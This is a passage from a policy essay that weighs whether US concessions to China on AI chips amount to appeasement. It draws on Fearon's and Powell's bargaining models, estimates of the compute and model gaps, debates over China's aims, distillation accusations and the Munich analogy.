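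With s = 0.5, the demander can raise its share to 0.509 in the first round. The defender keeps 0.491, and its option of fighting next round is worth 4.009 after discounting. Together these add up to the same 4.5. Each later concession is about 9% smaller than the one before, and the demander's share settles at 0.6. At that point peace and war are both worth 4 to the defender, so it would fight over any further demand.

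With s = 2, the first concession is only 0.0026, because the defender can see how much each slice will weaken it. But the concessions now grow by about 5% a round. By round 35 the demander holds about 77% of the territory and would be certain to win a war. In round 36 the defender lets it take the rest.

The general formula for the resting point is 0.5 + c(1 − δ)/(1 − s). With s = 2 this gives 0.45, but the balance there is unstable. A demander that starts with slightly more than 0.45 gains ground every round, while one that starts with slightly less has to make concessions to stop the defender from attacking. Fearon calls a slope above 1 "offense dominance" and a slope below 1 "defense dominance". Under defense dominance, a defender that gives up land grows unhappy faster than it grows weak, so it eventually stands firm. The defender loses strength faster than it gains reasons to fight under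 offense dominance.

This supports part of what critics of appeasement believe. A state can lose everything through a series of concessions, none of them worth a war. Yet the defender isn't making a mistake in either case, since it does exactly as well as if it had fought at the start. That result depends heavily on discounting. With δ at 0.9, the defender values an outcome in round 36 at about 2.5% of what it would be worth today, and a government that cared more about its country's distant future would be less willing to accept that loss. In the model, more patient defenders make much smaller concessions, so the process takes longer.

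### When a small concession can cause a war

There has been no fighting so far because the demander can always find a slice small enough for the defender to tolerate, but that stops being true if p(x) jumps. In Fearon's geographical examples, a state that gains a foothold across a river, or on high ground such as the Golan Heights, may suddenly become far more likely to win.

Suppose that δ is still 0.9 and that war reduces each side's payoff by 0.5. The two sides hold equal territory, but the demander has the better army and would win a war 60% of the time. The demander expects 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 from fighting and only 5 from keeping half, so it won't accept the present division. Suppose also that any further gain would raise its chance of winning to 90%. The defender expects 3.5 if it fights now. If it gives up even a little territory, it can expect 0.5 this round and a total of about 0.45 from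 all later rounds, so it refuses and the two go to war.

Both sides would have done better with a permanent division of, say, 58 to 42. But the demander can't credibly promise to stop there, because crossing the river would make it strong enough to demand more.

Fearon finds that war requires one state to be dissatisfied already, meaning it would rather fight than live with the present division forever. The jump alone would therefore not have caused this war. With a 50% chance of winning at the even split, the demander would have expected 4.5 from fighting and 5 from peace, so the defender could have refused without starting a war.

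### How well this fits AI

Unlike territory, compute is something countries buy or build. China can't present Washington with a fait accompli by occupying an Nvidia factory. The world's stock of chips also keeps growing, so China can have more compute every year while its share falls.

The difference matters most after a refusal. Fearon's defender makes concessions because its only alternative is war. If the United States declines to sell China a chip, it keeps the chip or sells it to someone else, and Beijing is very unlikely to fight over the H200. Beijing therefore couldn't use chip sales to impose the step-by-step loss of everything in the steep case. Washington would have to choose that loss by approving each licence. The model fits better where Beijing can punish a refusal, as it can by withholding rare earths.

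Nuclear weapons raise a further problem, because a nuclear war between the United States and China would surely cost each side more than the whole prize. In the example, this means a cost of more than 10 each, so neither state would ever prefer war to the existing division. Fearon shows that the slope then no longer settles the outcome, which depends instead on details such as who gets to make the offers.

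The slope still matters for judging premise 3. Washington should be reluctant to concede any AI resources if a small change in relative resources makes a large difference to a country's power, but modest concessions are unlikely to start a slide if the difference is small. For chips, the slope depends on how much extra compute improves a country's models and how much that improvement strengthens its position in a conflict.

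### A large lead in chips and a small one in models

The United States has far more compute than China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published by the research group Epoch AI in November 2026, estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the site's capacity as equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips, which implies that Colossus 2 has the equivalent of more than a million. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of 141,000 by early 2028.

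Huawei may also be falling further behind Nvidia in production. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in favour of tighter controls, cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. One of Huawei's problems is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 but 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese production increases. But it also expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte by then, up from nearly three times. Multiplying the 2028 figures implies that Huawei would produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia.

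The gap between models is much smaller, though estimates vary. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. In April, CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for testing AI models, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. The Chinese company Moonshot claimed that Kimi K3, which it released in July, matched the best American models, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took a similar view. Chris McGuire, speaking in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, said K3 was closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities. By late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a gap of up to nine months.

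Other estimates are lower. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says that the gap has narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, reports that the performance gap is at a record low of about 3%. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 looked about as good as American models that were two months old. On CAISI's tests, which included private ones, V4 looked like a model that was eight months old. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks: models that anyone can download were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Companies can prepare for a public test, even unintentionally, by training on material that resembles it. A gap in percentage points is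 even harder to interpret, because the best models score close to 100% on many older tests and have little room to pull ahead.

The better estimates seem to put America's lead over China in AI models at six to nine months, which is surprisingly short given its advantage in chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Taken at face value, these numbers suggest that large increases in compute produce small gains in models, in which case selling China some chips would shorten the gap by a few weeks or months.

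Anthropic explains the small gap differently, arguing that Chinese laboratories keep up by evading the export controls and by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The White House has accused Moonshot of doing both, by training K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data taken from American laboratories. If this is how Chinese companies keep up, official figures for China's own chips understate what its best laboratories use, and some of their progress depends on American models. The slope could then be much steeper than it looks. A government worried about the gap would also gain more from stopping distillation than the argument about chip sales suggests.

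In at least one area, cyberattacks, a short lead in models seems to bring a large advantage in power. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American governments, gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The best American models took full control of the target for 20 of them on average, and K3 for none. A lag of about six months therefore separated models that could often carry out the most serious kind of attack from one that couldn't. But part of that advantage was already disappearing, since K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one attempt out of ten, which only a few American models had done before it.

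### Could a lead become decisive?

Those who think a lead in AI could become decisive argue first that leads compound. Anthropic argues that a laboratory with more compute can run more experiments and so find more efficient ways to train models, which makes its compute go further. As models do more of the research, they also help to build their successors. The company thinks tighter controls and action against distillation could lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

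If automated research speeds up progress, a lead of the same number of months also gives a larger advantage. Suppose the best models double in capability every eight months, on some suitable measure. A country eight months behind has models half as capable. If automation cut the doubling time to two months, the same lag would leave that country with models a sixteenth as capable, until it could automate its own research. At some point the leader might be able to break into any of its rival's networks or design weapons the rival could not counter, and could use these abilities to keep the rival from ever catching up.

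There is some evidence that AI is accelerating AI research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because Claude, its AI model, writes much of it. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since more code isn't necessarily better code. Researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, have modelled whether such feedback could become self-sustaining. Engineers who write code faster still have to wait for experiments, which need compute. That limits the acceleration, but it also helps whichever country has more chips.

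Progress has so far been too uneven to look like a single leap. DeepSeek V4 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a test of graduate-level science (90% to 96%) but was well behind on a private test of software engineering (44% to 78%). Governments and armies also have to use models before they gain any power from them. Anthropic itself thinks the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. The lead it hopes for, 12 to 24 months, is also shorter than the three years in Amodei's comparison with medieval swordsmen.

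Nuclear weapons are the strongest reason to doubt that any lead would let one country dictate to the other. Fearon discusses them in a chapter for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He argues that AI able to match people at most kinds of work won't let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in one strike, or build a perfect defence against them. An attacker couldn't test either plan realistically beforehand, and the defender could respond with decoys, random movements, computers disconnected from any network and other ways of delivering its weapons. So even a country with huge economic and conventional military advantages couldn't safely invade a nuclear power.

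This argument is persuasive about invasion, but it covers less of what Bostrom meant by a decisive strategic advantage. A state could impose much of its will on its rival through cyberattacks, economic pressure or subversion without provoking a nuclear response. Fearon himself thinks AI might help attackers undermine a society from within.

Leads are also hard to keep. Asia Society points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted just four years, and argues that competitors can copy advanced AI as it evolves. The United States gained no lasting control over Soviet policy in those years, though its arsenal was small for most of them. The comparison also helps the critics because four years would be a very long lead in AI. If a decisive advantage is possible at all, the leader would have to gain and use it much faster.

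On present evidence, a country that fell a year behind in AI could suffer serious harm in cyber conflict and perhaps on the battlefield, but it would probably still be able to deter an attack that threatened its existence. That puts AI somewhere between Fearon's two cases. Washington therefore has good reason to guard its lead in compute, but much less reason to believe that one batch of chips would start an unstoppable decline.

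### What Washington could take back

Premise 3 also says that the United States couldn't recover what it concedes. This is true of some concessions and false of others.

Washington can stop future chip shipments but cannot recall chips already sold. A large enough sale could matter for years. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s exported in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. By July, actual sales were far below three million.

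But chips quickly lose value relative to the frontier, even if they still work. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, a batch of chips that could match the largest site today will have only an eighth of the largest site's capacity in 21 months. This is less reassuring to anyone who expects the decisive period to come soon. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, and chips sold in 2026 would still be useful then. Whatever Chinese companies had learned from training models on them would remain useful for longer.

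Renting out computing power is easier to reverse than selling chips. When a Chinese company uses chips in a data centre abroad, the operator can cut off its access, if the operator obeys American rules and knows who its customer is. A government that wanted to offer China some compute in return for cooperation would therefore do better to rent it out, though Beijing would presumably value it less because access could be withdrawn.

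Chipmaking machines fall in between. They last much longer than a generation of chips and let the buyer produce new chips, so selling them gives away more than selling the chips they make. But they need parts and maintenance, which foreign suppliers can withhold. Anthropic wants to restrict the servicing of machines already in China as well as new sales.

Know-how can't be taken back once engineers have learned how to make a part or train a model. Nor can a developer recall a model that it has let anyone download, because copies will survive. An American laboratory can block a Chinese competitor from querying its models, but it can't remove what the competitor's own model has already learned from the answers. Concessions that pass on know-how, such as joint research on training methods or licences to make advanced chips in China, therefore deserve the most suspicion. They would transfer far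 more lasting power than a shipment of the chips themselves.

A limit on America's own development is different because it hands nothing over. The government can lift it, and the laboratories will still have their chips, staff and models, though they will have lost time. Suppose the United States leads by eight months and pauses for six while China continues at its usual pace. The lead shrinks to two months, and it stays there if both countries then advance at the same speed.

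That calculation may exaggerate the loss. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down together without a deal with China. They separate what China can do with its own compute, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and similar means. The more China depends on American models, the more its progress would slow if those models stopped improving. If half of China's progress came from those models and stopped during the six-month pause, China would gain three months instead of six, and the American lead would fall to five months. Blocking distillation before a pause would therefore make the pause safer, because a laboratory that slowed down while letting rivals train on its best models would still be helping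 them catch up.

Pledges are the easiest concessions to take back. A government that promises not to sabotage a rival's data centres loses something only if it passes up an opportunity that won't return, such as the last chance to stop a dangerous project through sabotage.

The charge of irreversibility therefore applies most to transfers of know-how and machines, partly to chip sales, and least to the mutual limits and assurances that critics sometimes group with them. But a lead of six to nine months is too short to survive a long one-sided pause, and if the next year or two were decisive, even a temporary loss could have permanent effects.

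### Why a threshold helps both sides

Suppose a country's power increases abruptly once its AI reaches a certain level, as a state's power does when it crosses Fearon's river. That level might be the point at which AI can do all of AI research, or can find and disable a rival's missiles. Nobody knows whether such a threshold exists or where it would be.

Critics of accommodation can use this possibility to support their case. If China is close to the threshold, a modest shipment of chips could take it across and do harm far out of proportion to the size of the sale. Past concessions that did little damage would be no guide to the next one, and Washington might not learn that a concession was dangerous until it had made it. An American government that took the threshold seriously would want a wide margin and would not trade a six-month lead for goodwill.

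But China can also anticipate the threshold, and if the United States races to reach it, Beijing faces the same choice as Fearon's defender at the river. Suppose China has half of what is at stake and a 40% chance of winning a war today, and an American breakthrough would cut that chance to 5%. With the same δ and c as before, attacking now is worth 3.5 to China and waiting is worth 0.5. An American promise not to exploit the breakthrough would be hard to believe, for the same reason that the demander's promise was. Preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later, becomes tempting even to a government that would have been content with the status quo.

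But China would do better to wait if the cost of war rose from 0.5 to anything above 3.5, and a nuclear war would cost far more than that. So the fear of retaliation that protects China against American domination also protects the United States against a Chinese preventive war. China would lose much less by launching a cyberattack on a data centre or sabotaging its power supply, and the victim might not be able to prove who did it. A sprint would be most likely to provoke attacks of this kind. The idea of mutual assured AI malfunction is an attempt to turn the threat of such attacks into a deterrent, but they could still escalate.

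Fearon may be right that AI won't let a country disarm a nuclear rival, but Beijing would also have to believe it. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders think the technology can do, so fear of a disarming strike could prompt an attack even if such a strike were impossible. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, warns in the same collection that a state that expects to lose its deterrent may feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first".

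Sarah Kreps defends speed because she thinks the danger comes mainly from a long period in which neither country knows how far the other has got. She thinks a faster and more open race might give both a clearer view of the risks. Her argument depends on openness, which is hard to combine with a race to gain a lead the other side can't counter. Brundage objects that competition makes companies and governments cut corners on safety, so a faster race would also bring more accidents.

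A critic who rejects chip sales because a threshold may be near must therefore accept that an American sprint towards it would be dangerous for the same reason. The possible threshold is a reason for Washington to keep its present lead and refuse transfers it couldn't reverse. To justify seeking a much larger lead, the critic must also argue that Beijing would let the United States gain one.

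## Are China's aims in AI limited or expansive?

How Beijing would use an American concession or react to an American sprint depends on what it wants. Premise 1 is that it wants much more than safety. Critics of accommodation tend to take this for granted, but scholars who have read thousands of Chinese official texts disagree about whether it is true. Even if they settled the question of China's aims in Asia, what it wants from AI would remain open.

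### Why motives matter

In a 2011 article for GW Research, political scientist Charles Glaser distinguishes security-seeking states, which are content with what they have, from greedy states, which want more even if nobody threatens them. He explains that a policy that works on the first kind can fail badly on the second.

The United States might station more missiles in the western Pacific. If China is greedy and is considering an attack on a neighbour, the missiles mean it would suffer heavier losses, which may persuade it to drop the idea. If China only wants security, there is no attack to deter. Its generals see new missiles within range of their cities, can't be sure what they are for, and order more of their own, which leaves the United States less safe despite the money it spent.

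If a rival withdraws some missiles, a security-seeking China can safely cut its own forces, and Glaser points out that this would also show that greed wasn't behind its build-up. A greedy China would keep its forces and could attack its neighbours more easily. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) calls deterrence the standard prescription for dealing with a greedy state and says that an insecure one is a harder problem.

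American hawks and doves had this disagreement during the Cold War. Hawks thought the Soviet Union was bent on expansion, so they wanted to compete with it militarily, while doves thought it was mostly reacting to American threats, so they wanted to calm its fears. Glaser saw a similar division forming over China in 2011. He was fairly optimistic because the Pacific Ocean and nuclear weapons let the United States and China protect their vital interests, but he saw Taiwan as a worrying exception.

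### A rival whose aims are unclear

Governments rarely know for certain what a rival wants. Powell (1996), in *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, modelled this problem for a declining state, using features of Britain's position in the 1930s. The declining state would rather meet the rising state's aims than fight if they are limited, but if they are unlimited it would rather fight early, before it weakens further. If it stands firm early, however, it may bring on a war with a rival that would soon have been satisfied. Powell found that the declining state generally makes a series of concessions.

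Powell asks how much the rival wants, whereas Glaser asks why. A state that wants only one province, and wants it for reasons other than fear, is greedy in Glaser's terms but has limited aims in Powell's. Conceding to it may still be sensible.

A calculation far simpler than Powell's, with invented numbers, shows the trade-off. Suppose that fighting now would cost the defender 4. Conceding costs 1 if the rival's aims are limited. If they are unlimited, conceding costs 6, because the defender loses what it gave away and then has to fight anyway from a worse position. If p is the probability that the aims are limited, the expected cost of conceding is:

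1 × p + 6 × (1 − p) = 6 − 5p

This is less than 4 when p is above 0.4, so the defender should concede even if it thinks unlimited aims are somewhat more likely than not.

The answer depends heavily on how delay changes the defender's relative strength. If the rival is growing fast, the loss from a later war might be 12 instead of 6. The expected loss from conceding is then 12 − 11p, and p has to be above about 0.73 for conceding to be the better choice. If the defender is growing stronger, the loss from a later war might be only 3. The expected loss from conceding is then 3 − 2p, which is below 4 whatever the rival wants, so the defender can wait and see.

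However, waiting helps only if the rival's behaviour reveals its aims. A rival with unlimited aims benefits from looking satisfied until it is strong enough to stop pretending. If it does so, the defender gives up strength while learning very little.

### Which way time runs in AI

The declining state in Powell's model gets weaker as it waits. The United States, by contrast, leads in AI, and its lead in chip production may be growing. If that continues, Washington can give Beijing the benefit of the doubt for a while, because it will be better placed to resist later if its trust proves misplaced.

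But some concessions would change which country gains from delay. Selling China millions of advanced chips would speed up its AI development, whereas a channel for discussing AI accidents would not. The United States also doesn't lead in everything that would matter in a war. China is rapidly adding nuclear warheads and has modernised its armed forces within a generation, so delay could favour the United States in AI but China in the seas around Taiwan.

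The balance might also change abruptly. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, doubts that China is racing America to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. But *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as finding it plausible that AI will at some point let whoever is ahead keep and extend their lead indefinitely. If Chinese leaders believe this, they face Powell's problem themselves. China is weaker, it may be losing ground, and its leaders don't know whether an America with such a lead would have limited or expansive aims. American essays that recommend a decisive advantage give them some reason to expect expansive ones.

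Washington also loses far less by refusing to sell a chip than by fighting the war in Powell's model. Suppose refusing means a loss of 0.5 instead of 4 and doesn't make China any more dangerous. Washington should then refuse even if it is certain that China's aims are limited, since conceding would still mean a loss of 1. Evidence about China's aims therefore matters less for chip sales than for mutual limits, where refusing may lead to years of expensive and risky competition.

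### Two readings of official texts

In *The long game*, Rush Doshi (2021) argues that China has been trying to displace the United States since the end of the Cold War. Doshi, who later worked on China policy in the Biden White House, looks for a strategy in the party's institutions, its conduct and its texts, including memoirs, biographies and daily records of senior officials. He finds three phases. From 1989 China tried to blunt American power in Asia, for example by buying mines, submarines and missiles to keep the US Navy at a distance. From 2008 it built up its own power in the region, with aircraft carriers and a new infrastructure bank. Since 2016, he argues, it has sought to replace the United States as the world's leading state by 2049, partly by seizing the "commanding heights" of new technologies such as AI.

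Each change followed events that altered Beijing's view of American power. China became more ambitious after the 2008 financial crisis, and again after Britain voted to leave the European Union and Americans elected Trump. In January 2021, shortly after rioters stormed the US Capitol, Xi said "time and momentum are on our side". If Doshi is right, Chinese ambition grows when America seems to be in decline. That should trouble anyone who wants to accept parity in AI, because Beijing might well take it as another sign of decline. But none of the events Doshi describes was a concession to China.

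His account of the early years also fits the theory that China acts from fear. He says Beijing began to blunt American power because the Tiananmen Square massacre, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse suddenly made it feel much more threatened. A frightened state would buy weapons that keep a foreign navy away. He had less evidence for global ambitions, because that phase had begun only about five years before he wrote.

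Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *What Does China Want?*, which draws on 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches. They used software to track the expressions "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West" and "no intention to replace the United States" in official sources. They argue that China is a status quo power that worries more about the regime's stability than about expansion abroad. They say that almost all its major concerns go back at least to the nineteenth century, and that its claims have not multiplied even though its economy grew from $1.2 trillion in 2000 to $17 trillion in 2023.

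The same journal then published four critical letters (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues 2026, *Correspondence*). Gruffydd-Jones (2026) objects that the data show only what China says it wants. Kang and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They pointed out that primary schools teach the official line, so it is at least what the party wants its people to believe. Gruffydd-Jones replies that a government need not share the beliefs it teaches. Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall add that searching for the words "the United States" misses crucial evidence, because Beijing usually uses euphemisms when it attacks America.

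Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a newsletter article that reprints the study's introduction, defends it by arguing that a government suffers politically if it visibly contradicts what it has told 1.4 billion people. This argument has some merit, but Chinese schools also teach that Taiwan belongs to China, so by the same reasoning Beijing would find it hard to give up the island. One of the newsletter's readers observed that rising powers have rarely announced a wish for hegemony, and suspected that China's official language would sound much the same whatever China intended. Beijing also has a practical reason to sound peaceful. According to Perry World House's *The Defensive Aggressor*, it hopes to divide America from its allies by presenting itself as the predictable power.

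Some of Doshi's documents are more revealing than newspaper articles because they record what officials told each other in private. But he has to judge which passages represent the party's real thinking, and a scholar who expects to find a grand strategy may give too much weight to passages that sound like one. The study by Kang and colleagues is less open to this selection, but it relies on statements the party wrote for publication.

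### The South China Sea and Taiwan

China's neighbours can judge its aims by its actions as well as its speeches. Chinese ships have repeatedly confronted Philippine vessels in the South China Sea, and China has built military bases on artificial islands there. Kang and colleagues answer that every country in the region is reclaiming land and militarising islets in these waters. One of the letters replies that their study seriously overlooks the clashes. It adds that even if Beijing's goals are old and unchanged, China now acts more often and takes greater risks because it has the means.

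A question raised in Pekingnology is whether growing power has widened the list of things for which China will use coercion, or has only led it to enforce an old list harder. John Mearsheimer expects the list to grow, and predicts in The National Interest's *Can China Rise Peacefully?* that a richer China will try to dominate Asia as the United States dominates the Western Hemisphere. Other scholars, cited in *So What About a Power Shift?*, doubt that there is a simple link between China's power and its aggressiveness at sea. In an interview quoted by Kaiser Kuo (2025) in *What Does China Want?*, Da Wei, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says that China isn't eager to become the world's leading country and lacks the capability to fill the gap America is leaving. His remark about capability is less reassuring than the one about eagerness, because advanced AI might provide that capability.

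American policy on AI depends less than it seems on whether China's aims widen as it grows stronger or it simply pursues the same aims with more force. Even if its aims never change, AI that improves its armed forces would still make a war over Taiwan more likely.

Taiwan is hard to classify. Kang and colleagues say the rest of the region accepts it as Chinese, which makes Beijing's wish to rule it look like a defence of the status quo. But Beijing has not controlled the island for more than a century, as Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *What Does China Want?* notes, and the Taiwanese strongly oppose its claim. Glaser defines a security-seeking state as one that protects the territory it currently controls, so by his definition China is greedy about Taiwan, even if it believes the island is rightfully its own. *Scared Strait* (Kuo, Hunzeker and Christopher, 2024) argues that there is no security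 dilemma over the island, since the term applies to states with defensive aims.

A state can be greedy and still have limited aims. *A U.S.-China Grand Bargain?* (Glaser, 2015) proposed that the United States end its commitment to defend Taiwan if China settled its maritime disputes peacefully and accepted American forces in East Asia for the long term. This would be accommodation rather than appeasement, because China would have to give something in return. The bargain makes sense only if gaining Taiwan would satisfy Beijing. Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official quoted by Kang and colleagues, thinks that China could turn next to the Philippines or Vietnam if it controlled Taiwan. Doshi rejects grand bargains because he thinks they underestimate China's ambitions. The offer has also become riskier since 2015, because China could gain much of the compute that Washington is trying to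 withhold if Taiwan's chip factories survived a takeover.

There is good evidence that China wants Taiwan and control of disputed waters, and that it pushes harder as it gets stronger. It is much less clear whether China wants to drive America out of Asia or lead the world. "Selectively revisionist", a description that Kaiser Kuo attributes to the analyst Ali Wyne, seems about right. Someone who found Doshi and Kang equally convincing would put the chance of limited aims at 0.5. In the calculation above, that is high enough to justify a concession if the loss from a later war is set at 6, but not if it is set at 12.

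### Is China racing to superintelligence?

A country's overall aims don't determine its aims in AI. China might want only Taiwan and the survival of its regime, yet still race for superintelligence because it feared that America would get there first. Or it might want to lead the world but decide that the surest way was to use ordinary AI in its factories and exports. Its conduct in the South China Sea is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is trying to develop the most advanced AI.

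Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* that China's AI strategy prioritizes long-term development, while Silicon Valley pursues superintelligence. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Elsewhere he describes the story of a China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote this conclusion in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and largely agree. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they don't find China talking or acting in public as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence.

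American technology companies have promoted the idea of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, finds it in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and testimony to Congress. The investor Marc Andreessen used it in an essay against AI safety regulation, where he called Chinese global dominance the greatest risk of AI. Companies that want subsidies or lighter rules gain from such talk, which is a reason to discount what they say about Beijing but not evidence of what Beijing is planning.

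The behaviour of Chinese companies is better evidence for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. Several of them let anyone download their best models, and a government that expected AI to give it a decisive advantage would be unlikely to allow this for long. But a company that is behind also has a commercial reason to give its models away. Free models attract users who would otherwise pay an American competitor, and the company might stop offering them if it took the lead.

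China's emphasis on applications has a similar weakness as evidence of limited aims. A country short of advanced chips would concentrate on using AI well even if it badly wanted superintelligence, because it couldn't yet compete at the frontier. Chinese policy would look much the same if the country's leaders were simply more interested in using AI in factories and hospitals. Selling China more chips could change the policy if scarcity explains it, but if the leaders' interests do, most of the chips would go to those uses.

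There are also signs that China's interest in AI goes beyond applications. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba among the established companies trying to build superintelligence, and cite a Bloomberg report that its chief executive had made AGI the company's main objective. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge an NBC report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Brakel (2024), in *Panda vs. Eagle*, mentions a state-backed programme to develop AGI. Its director, Zhu Songchun, and the science minister, Yin Hejun, both opposed any restraint.

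Brakel nevertheless thought that the cautious side was winning. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (computer science's highest honour), and Xue Lan, who heads the state's expert committee on AI governance, had both warned that reckless AI development could threaten humanity. In June 2024 Xi sent Yao a letter of praise, and the following month he raised the risks of AI at a meeting of the party's Central Committee. Brakel works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, and the field has changed enormously in the two years since his account. His account does show that senior Chinese figures disagreed, so China may not have had a single set of aims in AI that critics or their opponents could identify.

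Military-civil fusion is more clearly state policy. Under this programme, the Chinese government pushes companies and universities to share technology with the armed forces, so a model built to sell advertising could be used to help plan a blockade. That matters a good deal when deciding what to sell to a Chinese company. It is weaker evidence of why Beijing wants the technology, because a government that feared attack would also want its best engineers to work on defence, and the Pentagon buys AI from American companies too.

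Even if China isn't racing now, it could start, and Rendall and colleagues think it may feel compelled to if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way. They also note that Washington has not raced consistently, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls. A critic can accept both points and still object that China could change course faster than the United States could rebuild a lead it had given up.

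### The distillation campaigns

In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, accused Chinese companies of something closer to theft in a joint advisory on distillation. The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies say that since 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens, or small pieces of text, from exchanges with Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. They say the companies tried to avoid detection by sending requests through several cloud providers and through resellers that hide the customer's identity. The agencies believe the Chinese government was probably aware.

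CyberScoop reports that the agencies see the scale of the campaigns as a sign that distillation is a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI. In earlier written testimony to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, Yusuf Mahmood described the party as "desperate to usurp American leadership". When the White House made a similar accusation in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

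Even if the agencies are right on every point, distillation is weak evidence of expansive aims. It saves time and money, so a company that cared only about profit would be tempted to do it. A government would have reason to tolerate it whether it feared American dominance or hoped to dominate others. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* reports that the agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique. They object that the companies broke the American laboratories' terms of use and took capabilities that those laboratories restrict.

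Distillation also suggests that the Chinese companies are still trying to catch up, since a model trained on another model's answers can't easily overtake it through distillation alone. Axios reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models might not last as American companies got better at detecting the practice.

The distillation campaigns matter more for judging whether China would keep an agreement. A mutual limit on AI would require Beijing to police companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. If its officials knew about the distillation and let it continue, they might also ignore violations of a treaty. If they didn't know, they may not be able to supervise their own laboratories. In either case, Washington would need to be able to check compliance without relying on Beijing's word.

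## Does the comparison with the 1930s hold?

Critics who doubt Beijing's word can point to Munich, where Adolf Hitler promised in September 1938 to respect what remained of Czechoslovakia. Less than six months later, his army occupied Prague. According to premise 4, the 1930s show what happens when democracies make concessions to an expansionist dictatorship. Whether this history is a useful guide to US chip policy depends on why those concessions failed and whether the same causes are at work now.

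### From the Rhineland to Prague

Hitler came to power in 1933 and soon began to rearm Germany in breach of the Treaty of Versailles, the 1919 peace settlement. In 1935 Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy 35% as large as its own. In March 1936 German troops marched into the Rhineland, a region bordering France that Germany had agreed to keep free of soldiers. Only three battalions crossed to the left bank of the Rhine, but Britain and France did nothing. Germany annexed Austria in March 1938 and met no resistance.

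Hitler then demanded the Sudetenland, the mostly German-speaking edge of Czechoslovakia, and prepared to invade. At Munich, Britain, France and Italy agreed to let him have it. The Czech government, abandoned by its allies, gave up a fifth of the country without fighting, according to The New York Review of Books. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, came home promising "peace for our time". After Hitler took Prague in March 1939, Chamberlain guaranteed Poland's independence. Germany invaded Poland that September, and Britain and France declared war.

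Hitler's aims made a war very hard to avoid. Record's *Appeasement Reconsidered* (2005) says he wanted a German-ruled Europe and knew he couldn't get one without fighting. No concession would have satisfied him. Responsible Statecraft's *It's time to retire the Munich analogy* adds that threats might have changed his tactics but not his belief that he needed a general war and could win it.

If this is right, Munich is poor evidence for premise 2. Record grants that each concession increased Hitler's appetite and his contempt for British and French leaders, but Hitler didn't need concessions to want a war. The more serious charge against Chamberlain, that he let Germany grow stronger before a war that was coming anyway, supports premise 3.

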